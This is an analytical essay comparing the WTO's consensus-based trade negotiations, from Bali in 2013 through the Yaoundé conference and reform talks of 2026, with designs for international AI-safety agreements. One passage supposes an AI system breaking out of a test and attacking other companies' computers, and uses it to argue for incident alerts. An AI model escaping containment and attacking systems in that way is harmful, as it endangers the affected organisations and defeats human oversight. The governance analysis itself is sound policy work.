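Members had until 31 July 2014 to adopt the protocol that would add the Trade Facilitation Agreement to the WTO's treaties. India, where a new government had taken office in May, refused. It feared that once the customs rules were adopted, richer members would lose interest in negotiating on public food stockholding, and that its protection from legal complaints might run out in 2017. It did not object to the customs rules themselves.

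The deadline passed, and in November 2014 the United States and India agreed that the protection would last until members adopted a permanent solution. The General Council approved this wording and the protocol on 27 November. The Trade Facilitation Agreement took effect in February 2017, once two thirds of the members had accepted it.

After Bali, no rule tied customs procedures to grain stocks. India could still block the protocol to press its demand on grain stocks, because adoption required consensus. The delay was short because the demand was specific and easy to meet, since other governments only had to keep refraining from legal challenges.

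India's worry about losing its leverage was reasonable, and members still have no permanent solution in 2026. A former trade envoy told Kanth that the United States and other industrialised countries blocked progress on agriculture after they secured the Trade Facilitation Agreement. The accusation is anonymous and hard to test, and the farm talks had also failed in 2006 and 2008, when customs procedures were still part of the bargain.

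### Nairobi and the end of the round in practice

Shortly before the Nairobi conference of December 2015, the US Trade Representative, Michael Froman, wrote in an article quoted by Wilkinson that it was time for the world to "free itself of the strictures of Doha". Many developing countries wanted ministers to reaffirm the Doha mandate. The ministers' declaration noted that many members reaffirmed the mandate and wanted to conclude the round on that basis, while others did not reaffirm it because they believed new approaches were necessary.

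Under this wording, either closing the round or reviving it would take a consensus, and neither side had one. The committee that ministers set up at Doha to supervise the negotiations still meets, but nobody is trying to assemble the package. The farm talks do not depend on whether the round is closed or revived, since the 1994 Agreement on Agriculture itself tells members to continue negotiating, as *UPDATES* (2025) explains on Trade β Blog, which Peter Ungphakorn runs and Wolfe often writes for.

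Wilkinson describes the outcome as an exchange in which groups of members could now negotiate plurilateral agreements, but any new effort among all members would first have to return to the Doha mandate. He expected this to rule out a deal among the whole membership for the foreseeable future. That was too pessimistic, since members reached the fisheries agreement seven years later, although it covered a single subject already in the mandate.

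In Nairobi in 2015, ministers completed one part of the Doha package. Rich countries agreed to end farm export subsidies immediately, except on a few products, and most developing countries agreed to do so by the end of 2018. The EU had offered to end its own in 2004, on the condition that the rest of the farm deal followed. Negotiating the issue separately helped, but so did the passage of time, because by 2015 the EU had stopped paying these subsidies. It lost little by giving up the right to them and no longer insisted on something in return.

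About 50 members also agreed in Nairobi on a timetable for abolishing tariffs on 201 more information technology products. Each could write the cuts into its own tariff schedule, so they did not need to add a new agreement to the WTO's treaties.

### Fishing subsidies

Fishing subsidies had been on the Doha agenda since 2001. In June 2022 members adopted an agreement that bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks, and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. It took effect on 15 September 2025, after two thirds of members had accepted it, and binds only the members that have done so.

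Members made this progress by leaving out the hardest part, the subsidies that pay for more and larger boats than fish stocks can support. They tried and failed to settle it at their 2024 conference in Abu Dhabi. Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) predicts that subsidies for fleets that fish far from home will be a major issue when full negotiations restart in 2027. The chair, Leslie Ramsammy of Guyana, told members on 30 November that they were better placed than at the start of the year and that he wanted to start work on a text as early as possible in 2027, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

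The two parts remain linked. If members do not adopt comprehensive rules within four years of the first agreement taking effect, that agreement ends automatically unless the General Council decides otherwise. The deadline falls in September 2029, and the conference due in 2028 is probably the last before it. Unlike under the single undertaking, where a finished text had to wait for the others, the finished text here applies at once but expires if the rest never follows. This puts pressure on governments that value the first part to agree on the second. It also helps any government that dislikes both, because the Council normally decides by consensus and one objection could stop it from extending the agreement.

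### Investment facilitation

A group of WTO members began discussing investment facilitation in 2017 and finished the text of an agreement in 2023. The agreement would make investment rules easier to find and permits quicker to get. It now has 131 participants, or 79% of the membership, many of them poor countries.

Plurilateral agreements belong in Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty. Members can add one only by consensus, although the treaty allows votes on many other questions. According to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026), the participants have asked 12 times since February 2024 to add their agreement, and other members have blocked every request, with India acting alone at least once. The EU (2026) told the General Council in July that "virtually all members but one" had wanted to add the agreement at the Yaoundé conference in March.

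India objects that agreements among some members undermine a system meant for all of them, and that investment lies outside the WTO's mandate. The WTO treaty weakens the first objection because it has an annex for such agreements, though it also gives India the right to refuse. The second objection is stronger because in 2004 members ruled out work towards negotiations on investment during the Doha Round, which they have never formally ended.

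Support for the investment agreement is also less solid than one would expect from the number of participants. In October 2026 the African, Caribbean and Pacific group circulated a paper in which it said that plurilateral agreements must concern subjects within the WTO's mandate. Forty of the group's 64 members participate in the investment agreement. Trade β Blog remarked that India could have written much of the paper.

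The EU argues that the agreement will benefit even members that stay out, and has complained that disputes over WTO reform were holding the agreement "hostage". But if the agreement imposes nothing on India, the participants have little in it to offer India in return for its consent.

### The Yaoundé conference and the e-commerce moratorium

Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. The main substantive decision before them concerned the e-commerce moratorium, a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded films and software. Members first made this promise in 1998 and had renewed it since, usually for about two years at a time.

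*A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) traces how renewing the promise, once routine, became contentious. The promise cost almost nothing in 1998, when people bought few products digitally. As that trade grew, several developing countries worried about losing revenue and a tool for building their own digital industries. Members had also never agreed whether the promise covered the content, such as the value of a film, or only its transmission. Because renewal needed consensus at every conference, it gave governments regular leverage over other subjects. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal. In 2024 members renewed the promise only until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

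In Yaoundé the remaining dispute was over how long to extend the moratorium. India and South Africa had dropped their insistence that it should end. The United States had wanted to make it permanent but came down to nearly five years, until the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two years. The sides did not agree on a length, and the moratorium lapsed on 30 March.

WTO reform failed along with the e-commerce moratorium. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* reports that members had politically linked a wider set of reform discussions to approval of the moratorium, though no rule required this. The moratorium had also lapsed in 1999 and 2003, when the conferences in Seattle and Cancún collapsed over other subjects.

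Cameroon's trade minister, who chaired the meeting, said members had run out of time. In September his government gave a fuller explanation in a paper quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026). It said that most ministers leave after about two days, before members take decisions, and had done so at each of the last four conferences. That may explain why members could not agree on a figure between two and five years, though ministers who cared enough could have stayed.

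In May Türkiye announced that it would no longer block a temporary extension. A group of 23 members promised not to charge each other the duties from 8 May and invited others to join. But at its October meeting the General Council made no decision on the moratorium, which Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* described as "currently lapsed". Third World Network reported that diplomats were unsure whether Washington would now accept a two-year extension. The Council's last meeting of 2026 is due in late December.

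The practical effect has been small so far. Jose does not expect many governments to start charging duties soon, because they would struggle to identify and value what crosses their borders. The moratorium was also never enforceable through the WTO's dispute settlement system. But there is no longer a promise among all members not to charge such duties.

### The e-commerce agreement outside the rulebook

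A separate group has negotiated a full Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which includes a permanent ban on these duties among its participants. The EU says members first tried to write such rules for everyone and turned to a plurilateral agreement when that proved impossible. In February and December 2025, the participants asked the General Council to add the agreement to Annex 4, according to a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but both requests failed.

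On 28 March 2026, during the Yaoundé conference, the participants announced that they would bring the agreement into force among themselves while still trying to add it to the WTO's treaties. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT (2026), counted 66 participants, which account for about 70% of global trade, and later accounts give 67. The United States has not joined. The participants must now ratify the agreement and hope it will take effect by mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026).

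Under these interim arrangements, the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, acts as depositary, the official who receives and records each ratification. The WTO's staff would support the agreement, including in disputes. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes the long argument that followed at the General Council in July:

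- Pakistan had no objection to the agreement's contents, but complained that nobody had consulted other members about using the WTO's director-general and staff.
- India asked on what institutional basis the arrangements operated without a consensus, and warned about the precedent.
- The United States said that the agreement was "not a WTO agreement". In October it added that the director-general had no authority to act as depositary.
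- Brazil, which normally supports plurilateral work, joined those who questioned the arrangement's status.

The EU, Singapore and China defended the participants. The EU argued that nothing in the WTO's treaty prevents members from applying an agreement before it enters Annex 4, and that this agreement creates no obligations for non-participants. Okonjo-Iweala said that her role complied with international law and that WTO rules did not forbid it.

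The participants have the better case on the agreement itself, since governments can sign treaties with each other without asking the rest of the WTO. The objectors have a stronger case about the staff and the director-general, who work for all the members. If the objectors win that argument, the 67 participants could still apply the duty ban but would need their own officials to run the agreement.

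### The farm talks and the safeguard in late 2026

Members ended the Yaoundé conference without even a work plan for agriculture. They had also failed to agree on farm trade at their conferences in 2017, 2022 and 2024. Falconer's draft of December 2008 remains a reference for the talks, and according to Trade β Blog, members have never been as close to agreement since. In the first session after Yaoundé, in July, delegations mostly repeated positions they had held for years, and the chair blamed distrust.

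Delegates have had no new proposals to discuss, so the WTO's staff have been briefing them on the history of the talks. The 23 November briefing covered food export restrictions and the special safeguard mechanism. Many delegations said that ministers had already instructed them to negotiate on the safeguard, and they asked for quick work on a separate track. Some exporting members replied that they could not discuss it separately from opening farm markets, according to the WTO's *Members briefed on food export restrictions history, safeguard mechanism* (2026).

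Talks on stockholding are similarly stuck. About 80 developing countries want to negotiate from a proposal, now more than four years old, to change how the WTO calculates the support. At least one member said it would accept a solution only as part of a broader deal. The chair has called special sessions on the safeguard and stockholding for 25 January 2027. The last of the history lessons, on cotton, is planned for the same day.

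A 2024 note by WTO staff, reported by Kanth, listed the "jettisoning of the single undertaking" among three causes of the deadlock in farm talks. It said members had since found it harder to arrange trade-offs. This fits Wolfe's argument for bundling, but the Doha package had not produced a farm deal either. The other two causes do not depend on the rule: members disagree about priorities and the effects of farm policies, and about how well existing WTO rules can deal with problems such as food security and climate change.

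### The reform talks on decision-making

Members agreed in 2022 to work on reforming the WTO, and in June 2026 they appointed ambassadors to lead talks on four subjects, including decision-making. Members broadly agree on keeping consensus but differ on most of the details, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). The EU has suggested ways to deal with persistent blockages. In October members discussed papers from China, India and the United Kingdom on flexibility for members with different capacities and the place of plurilateral agreements (WTO, 2026).

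Members were still debating how to organise the discussion. Some wanted to move from the four broad subjects to narrower ones, and small delegations complained of too many meetings, as they had during the Doha Round. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) described the talks as having many ideas but poor prospects. More sessions took place in November, and at the end of the month Okonjo-Iweala told members that substantive negotiations had not resumed in any area. She urged them to use 2027 to prepare for the 2028 conference. The next general session on reform is due on 9 December.

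A formal change is very unlikely because the treaty requires every member to accept an amendment to the article on decision-making. The same requirement applies to amending most-favoured-nation treatment, which the United States wants to reform. More realistically, members could agree on informal limits, for example that a government should explain its objection or should not block a plurilateral agreement that does it no harm. Compliance would be voluntary, and members stopped observing an earlier, similar understanding about vital national interests.

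### The record of each negotiation

| Negotiation | Bundled? | Who could block it | Time taken | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doha package | yes, by rule | any member | 2001 to 2015 | abandoned, never closed |
| Trade facilitation | in a small package, then tied to stockholding by India | any member | talks from 2004, agreed in 2013 | in force since 2017 |
| Farm export subsidies | in a small package | any member | 2001 to 2015 | members agreed to end them |
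| Fishing subsidies, first part | largely separate | any member | 2001 to 2022 | in force since 2025 |
| Fishing subsidies, second part | tied to the survival of the first | any member | since 2022 | unfinished |
| Farm tariffs, safeguard and stockholding | not by rule, but governments link them | any member | since 2000 | deadlocked |
| Investment facilitation | no | any member, for a place in the treaties | text took 2017 to 2023 | blocked 12 times |
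| E-commerce agreement | no | any member, for a place in the treaties | launched in 2019 | outside the treaties, not yet in force |
| E-commerce moratorium | tied to WTO reform in 2026 | any member | renewed from 1998 to 2024 | lapsed in March 2026 |

The consensus rule applied to the successful negotiations as well as the failed ones, so it does not make agreement impossible. Members agreed when opponents had little to lose, as with export subsidies, or when others could meet their demands without giving up much, as with India in 2014. On farm tariffs and the safeguard, the main obstacle is still disagreement among the largest traders.

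The investment facilitation agreement is the best evidence that the consensus rule is an obstacle even when the single undertaking plays no part. Its participants had a finished text, asked for no commitments from other members and made up more than three quarters of the WTO's membership, but they still could not get the agreement added to the WTO's treaties. The lack of consensus also kept the e-commerce agreement out of the treaties, so its participants could go ahead only outside them.

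After the single undertaking ended, members no longer had to link subjects, but any member could still link them by withholding consent. Members also no longer had an agreed package from which to compensate a government that objected. In 2014 other members could offer India something on grain stocks. India might also be interested in exchanging the investment agreement for a permanent solution on stockholding, but farm exporters would then have to make a concession for an agreement that mostly benefits others.

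## Whether all-or-nothing AI agreements would stall in the same way

None of the main international efforts on AI uses a rule like the single undertaking, but some proposed treaties would tie several subjects together and could run into similar trouble. A package that needed every country's consent would probably stall, as Doha did, while one among the few countries that build the most powerful systems would face far fewer vetoes. But a small group can also fail to agree, as Lamy's group of seven members did in July 2008 before anyone else could object.

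Writers on AI treaties mostly look for models in arms control and environmental law. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) studies international security agreements, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites treaties on warships, missiles and the ozone layer. Trade comes up less often. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the GATT and the WTO's intellectual property agreement, as well as conventions on aviation and on safety at sea. Tech Policy Press's *Why free trade agreements are the best bet* argues that the WTO's mandate is too limited to govern AI and that a global treaty is "improbable, if not impossible". It recommends writing AI rules into free trade agreements instead. Comparisons with the Doha package are inferred from the trade record, and no AI negotiation has yet tested them.

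### Three forms of agreement

Under a single comprehensive treaty, governments might accept limits on how powerful an AI system anyone may train, and inspections of data centres, in return for advanced chips, money and a share of the benefits of AI. The drafts reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) concentrate on the limits. One, by Miotti and Wasil, would prohibit dangerous AI and create an international organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. The review also reports the opposing view, that governments could not ratify and carry out such treaties soon enough and should coordinate through existing bodies.

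Under a framework convention, governments first accept broad obligations, then fill in the details in later treaties called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider this the most workable option for AI. The convention normally sets common objectives, imposes general duties that are binding even if vague, and creates a regular conference to negotiate the protocols. A country can usually join the convention without joining a protocol it dislikes.

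The usual weakness of framework conventions is delay. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. But the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect only four months after its parent convention. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that the delays occur because governments tend to choose a framework when they are already deadlocked, so the protocols are hard to negotiate too.

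They therefore recommend a hybrid. It would set detailed obligations, verified from the start, wherever states already agree, and list protocols to negotiate on the rest, perhaps by fixed dates. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste similarly began with detailed rules on transport and added a protocol on liability later.

Common ground on AI can disappear quickly. In 2024, Villalobos and Maas suggested that states might agree to ban highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Companies now sell systems that carry out software tasks lasting a day or more, so a ban that once concerned hypothetical systems could now cover commercial products.

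The third option is a set of separate, specific pledges by governments and companies. These pledges usually have no means of enforcement, and breaking one does not release anyone from the others.

### Current efforts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Villalobos and Maas think it mostly repeats existing obligations and leaves large gaps, because it makes exceptions for private companies, national security, defence and work done before a system is deployed. Outside states can join only if all the parties consent, and many may not want to because they had little part in the negotiations. India gave that as one reason for staying out of the Council's earlier convention on cybercrime, much as ministers outside the Green Room objected to texts they had not helped to write.

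On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call. Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) counted six governments and reported that others could still join. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China are not on the list. The signatories made three commitments:

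- a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks
- responsibility for safety at every stage of a model's life, including a way for developers to shut models down
- shared information about serious incidents, and early warnings.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA criticized the declaration as too weak. The criticism is fair because developers promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

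Britain wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and use of AI for good. In Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham tells a parliamentary committee that the four principles were meant to start a conversation. The government's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies are all obstacles to an agreement.

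Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced a separate dialogue with China in September, together with a channel for AI incidents. In November President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He was speaking at a summit in Barbados, where participants also asked for shared regional pools of the chips used to run AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Two months earlier, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes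 frontier AI control call* (2026).

No published text from any of these efforts makes agreement on one subject depend on agreement on all the others. The Paris commitments don't depend on one another. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), Guterres suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. That would leave room to add more later. The Barbados summit put safety and computing power on the same agenda without making either a condition of the other.

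Governments could still link AI issues without an all-or-nothing rule. WTO members had no single undertaking to apply when they met in Yaoundé in March 2026, but a campaigner quoted in the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial* accused the United States of blocking everything else because it could not get a long enough ban on digital duties.

### The case for a package

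Governments that give something up will want something in return. The United States and China would give up the most under a limit on training powerful systems. China might refuse a limit that left it permanently behind, unless it got access to better chips. A country with no leading AI company would give up less, but might still ask why it should open its data centres to inspectors when it has so little computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. As with farm and industrial tariffs, agreements on limits and on chips might pass only if they were combined.

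Villalobos and Maas point to nuclear non-proliferation, where countries that accept limits on nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology. They suggest doing the same with some of the benefits of AI, or making access to members' markets depend on meeting safety standards. The Montreal Protocol similarly barred members from trading in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, and it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Members later added a fund to help poorer countries with the costs. The protocol is the best precedent for a bundle that worked, though it covered a few chemicals for which industry was already finding substitutes.

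Opt-outs could also do more damage in AI than in trade. When a country refused to sign a Tokyo Round code, the signatories could still trade with each other under it. If one large country stayed out of a limit on AI training, it could overtake the countries that accepted the limit, or build a system that endangered them. Those countries would then have less reason to keep to the limit. This is a reason to include every country able to train such systems, but not to require the consent of countries that cannot.

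An all-or-nothing AI agreement might be backed by the kind of credible threat that closed the Uruguay Round and that Doha lacked. The United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced AI chips, so they could refuse to sell chips to countries that don't join. This would put strong pressure on countries that import all their chips, but less on China, which makes chips of its own and is already under American export controls.

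Separate agreements could also split the world into two camps. In the split Villalobos and Maas describe, the United States and its allies would sign one treaty, with safety rules loose enough to protect their lead. Countries that felt excluded would sign another, perhaps led by China, with more emphasis on sharing benefits. China has already proposed a new body, described in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026). A framework convention could give both camps some shared obligations and a place to negotiate the rest.

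### The case for separate agreements

The strongest candidates for separate treatment are measures that help all countries and require little of them. If an AI system breaks out of a test and attacks other companies' computers, governments abroad need to know within hours, whether or not they have agreed on who may buy chips. Simpler customs procedures were a similar measure in the Doha package, and disputes over farming delayed them for years.

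Negotiators might want to hold back incident alerts as leverage. This could widen the range of possible deals on harder subjects, but if the talks failed, nobody would get the alerts. A government that withheld its alerts to win a concession on chips would also lose other countries' alerts, so its threat would not be very convincing.

Even alerts carry a risk, however, because a full report of an incident can reveal what a company's unreleased systems can do. Byrne, who questioned Burnham at the committee hearing, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company. An agreement on alerts would therefore have to specify which facts to share and with whom. The Paris signatories have so far only recognised the value of common categories for incidents and explored whether a new mechanism would help.

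A separate agreement on one issue cannot secure concessions that a country will make only in return for gains on another. If China will accept inspections only in return for chips, it will not join a stand-alone agreement on inspections.

### Five points of comparison

The table compares the Doha Round with three possible kinds of AI agreement. The AI columns are estimates, since no government has published such a package.

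| | Doha Round | Worldwide AI package | US-China AI package | Separate AI pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block it | any of more than 150 members | under consensus, any country | either government | nobody can stop the others |
| Can willing states go ahead alone? | only with everyone's consent | not under an all-or-nothing rule | no, both are needed | yes |
| What delay costs | trade gains below 0.1% of world output a year | possibly severe harm, at an unknown time | the same, plus a shift in who is ahead | little, except for governments that want more |
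| Can parties value the exchange? | roughly, but with no agreed measure | poorly | poorly, since each side hides what it has | fairly easily, since they give up little |
| Who must ratify | every member | every country in the package | both countries, including the US Senate if it is a treaty | usually no parliament |

The number of possible vetoes depends on where governments negotiate. G20 leaders normally issue joint declarations by consensus, so American or Chinese objections could block the Manchester Compact even if the other members agreed. Voting would avoid this, but it cannot make a government join. In 2017 a large majority of countries adopted a UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it. A UN majority could adopt limits on AI in the same way, and the countries that build the most powerful systems could still refuse to join.

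Companies also have more power over an AI agreement than exporters had over Doha. American farm groups could lobby Congress against a deal, but governments could still change tariffs without their help. AI companies hold much of the evidence about what their systems can do, and they operate the shutdown mechanisms. This is a good reason to have them sign alongside governments, as they did in Paris, but inspectors would need legal authority to enter a company that refused to admit them.

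Willing governments have more freedom on AI than at the WTO, where India has blocked an investment agreement among 131 members from being added to the organization's treaties. AI has no comparable rulebook, so the Paris signatories did not need anyone else's permission. Even at the WTO, a large group went ahead with its own e-commerce agreement, and IEP Bocconi's *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future* argues that the trading system may be better off after the meeting because of it.

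That freedom is most useful for testing, research and alerts. For limits on training, the critical mass might be as small as two countries, but both would have to join. American manufacturers faced the same problem in 2008, when they considered the chemical tariff deal pointless without China.

Delay in the Doha Round mostly left the rules of 1994 in place, but AI systems would keep changing while governments negotiated. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

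On that trend, time horizons would more than double during a four-month delay like the one India imposed on the customs agreement in 2014. They would roughly triple during a suspension like the one in 2006, and grow tenfold in the year that Guterres has asked for, from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. Doha ministers talked for 80 months before the Geneva meeting collapsed, which is enough time for 22 doublings, but nobody can sensibly project the trend that far. METR's tasks are also mostly software, and longer horizons do not translate directly into greater danger. But even if progress slowed to half METR's rate, horizons would still triple in a year, and the systems a treaty covered could be obsolete by the time ministers finished it.

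Rapid change in AI could push governments towards a deal or away from one. A government that fears losing control of its own systems has a reason to hurry, but one that expects to be well ahead of its rival next year may prefer to wait and bargain from a stronger position. Two rivals may both wait if each expects to be ahead.

Economists' estimates of Doha's gains differed by a factor of two, and ministers never agreed on how to compare farm and industrial tariffs. Governments negotiating over AI would find it even harder to value what they were exchanging. In a letter that Burnham read to the committee, the AI Security Institute called it "highly uncertain" how far AI could go in building more capable AI. A government therefore cannot know whether accepting a limit would mean giving up a slightly better product or a decisive lead. This uncertainty could make agreement easier if governments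 that do not know who will lead accept rules to protect whoever falls behind. In July 2008, Nath knew fairly well what he might gain and lose, and that knowledge did not make him more flexible.

Limits on AI could also resemble the American offer on farm subsidies, a cap about twice as high as actual spending. A generous limit on AI would be just as easy to accept, but it would start to constrain companies much sooner. If governments capped time horizons at 54 hours, twice the current best, companies would reach the cap in less than four months on METR's trend. A government that had thought the cap was symbolic might then find that it had made a real concession.

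A formal AI treaty would need the support of two thirds of the US Senate, which is harder to get than the majorities in both houses of Congress that a Doha deal would have needed. Presidents can make some agreements without the Senate, but Congress would still have to approve any spending in the package, and inspections of private companies would probably need a new law. Each added subject could therefore give another body the power to reject or change the deal. Other governments would then have the same reason to hold back concessions as they had in 2007, when the American president lost fast-track authority. A president can make pledges without Congress, but the next president can drop them just as easily.

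### A right to suspend AI limits

Any treaty limiting AI would have to address the fear that a rival might break the limit or stay out. Villalobos and Maas distinguish treaties that bind each country regardless of what others do from treaties in which each country's duties depend on whether the others meet theirs. Framework conventions are usually the first kind, but a limit on AI training would almost certainly have to be the second, since neither the United States nor China would hold back while the other went ahead.

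General treaty law lets countries suspend a treaty after a serious breach by another party. A special clause could go further, letting a country suspend its own limits as soon as any rival, inside or outside the treaty, passed a set threshold. Like a safeguard in the Doha talks, it would let a country temporarily go back on a concession when circumstances changed. Such a clause might be the only way to get a worried government to sign, but it would raise the same problems that ministers faced in Geneva: where to set the trigger, how to prove that a rival had passed it, and how to prevent abuse.

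Exporters feared that a trigger of 110% of past imports would go off during normal growth. A similar formula would be useless for AI if time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, because each year's level would be about 27 times the average of the previous three years. An AI trigger would have to be a fixed amount of computing power or a fixed test result. Fixed numbers go out of date, as in the WTO's food stockholding rules, which still use prices from the 1980s. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so an amount that is safe one year might be dangerous the next.

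Measurement errors add to the difficulty. Suppose countries A and B agree that nobody may use more than 100 units of computing power to train a system, and either may suspend the limit if inspectors measure the other's use as higher than a set trigger. The measurements are right on average, but each has a standard deviation of 10 units, so about two thirds fall within 10 units of the true figure. A trains ten systems a year, each exactly at the limit. B cheats once, training a system with 130 units.

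| Trigger | Chance that A sets it off at least once, though innocent | Chance that B escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 110 units | 82% | 2% |
| 120 units | 21% | 16% |
| 140 units | under 0.1% | 84% |

*The calculation assumes that errors are independent and follow a normal distribution.*

A country that expected to be falsely accused would want the trigger at 140, and one that feared cheating would want it at 110. They could argue about the number for years, as ministers did about the import trigger. Better inspections would help far more than adjusting the trigger. If they reduced the standard deviation to 5 units, then with a trigger of 115, A would be falsely accused about 1% of the time and B would be missed about 0.1% of the time. Negotiators should probably agree on inspections before they argue about the trigger.

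Customs officials count imports at the border, but Nath still argued that India's statistics were too patchy to show an import surge in time. Evidence about a rival's AI would be much harder to get, because the rival would hold most of it. Intelligence agencies might learn of a secret training run but refuse to reveal how they knew.

Under Lamy's "demonstrable harm" proposal, experts would have had 60 days to rule on a government's use of the safeguard. If METR's trend held, AI time horizons would grow by almost half in that time. A government that had to wait for the ruling might think it came too late. If governments could act first, one might finish training a new system before the experts found its use of the safeguard unjustified.

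An AI treaty could also be modeled on a 1936 naval treaty, in which the United States, Britain and France limited new battleships to 35,000 tons but allowed themselves to exceed this if a country outside the treaty did so. In early 1938 they suspected Japan of building larger ships and asked for assurances. Japan refused, and the three countries raised their limit to 45,000 tons without proof of what it was building. An AI treaty could likewise release its members from their limits if a country refused to admit inspectors, since a refusal is easier to prove than a hidden capability. This would not help against a country that admitted the inspectors and hid the system elsewhere.

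Finger found that rich countries' existing farm safeguard had worked as a general loosening of tariff limits, and exporters expected the same of the new one. A government that wanted to escape an AI limit could likewise abuse a suspension clause by exaggerating what its rival had done. The consequences would also be harder to undo, because a country that trains a powerful system during a suspension still has it afterwards, whereas a safeguard duty on rice ends after a year and the tariff returns to its old level. One false alarm could end the whole agreement, because if A suspends the limit and trains a system of 150 units, it may pass B's trigger and lead B to suspend too.

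Governments could reduce these risks by restricting what a suspension allows. A country might be allowed to raise its limit only to its rival's measured level, for a few months, and with inspectors still present. The farm safeguard was partly designed this way, with larger duties for larger import surges. But these restrictions would be weakest when a country believed its rival was about to gain a decisive lead, because it would then want to do more than match that rival.

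### Designs between a package and separate pledges

Members hardly used Doha's clause on early agreements, because each early agreement needed consensus and had to be counted later when members assessed the overall balance of the negotiations. An AI treaty could avoid both obstacles by setting in advance the conditions under which each part takes effect. Incident alerts might begin as soon as five named countries had accepted them, without a further vote and without counting as a concession in talks on later parts. Limits on training might begin only when both the United States and China had accepted them.

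Governments could also make an early part expire if the rest did not follow, as WTO members did with fishing subsidies. Their four-year deadline would be much too long for AI at the current pace. An expiry date would be a mistake for incident alerts, which are useful even if the other talks fail. An expiry date makes more sense for a provisional limit on training, which a government might accept for a year while negotiators worked on inspections, but not indefinitely. However, a government that disliked the limit could wait for it to expire.

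Villalobos and Maas suggest deadlines for protocols, but missing a deadline needs to have a consequence. Doha negotiators repeatedly missed theirs and faced no automatic penalty. A convention could withhold a benefit, such as access to shared computing power, until a country joined the safety protocol.

Small linked pairs of issues may be the most promising design for subjects that need an exchange. For example, the United States could trade chips for inspections. It could allow the sale of 100,000 advanced chips to Chinese data centres in ten equal batches, releasing each batch only after inspectors had checked how the buyers were using the last. Both sides could count chips and inspections, so they would not have to agree on the value of AI in general. If China turned the inspectors away after the third batch, it would keep 30,000 chips but not receive the other 70,000. The United States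 would risk much less than if it had delivered them all at once.

With a pair like this, inspectors would still see only the listed data centres, and American security officials might object to selling even the first batch. China might also think the offer too small if it expected to make comparable chips itself within a few years.

A second pairing, of shared computing power with common AI tests, would suit poorer countries better. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that participants in the Barbados summit wanted shared regional pools of computing power and that Guterres wants common methods for testing AI systems. Donors could fund the pools on condition that users ran the common tests on any powerful system they trained there. The pools could open even if the United States and China could not agree on limits.
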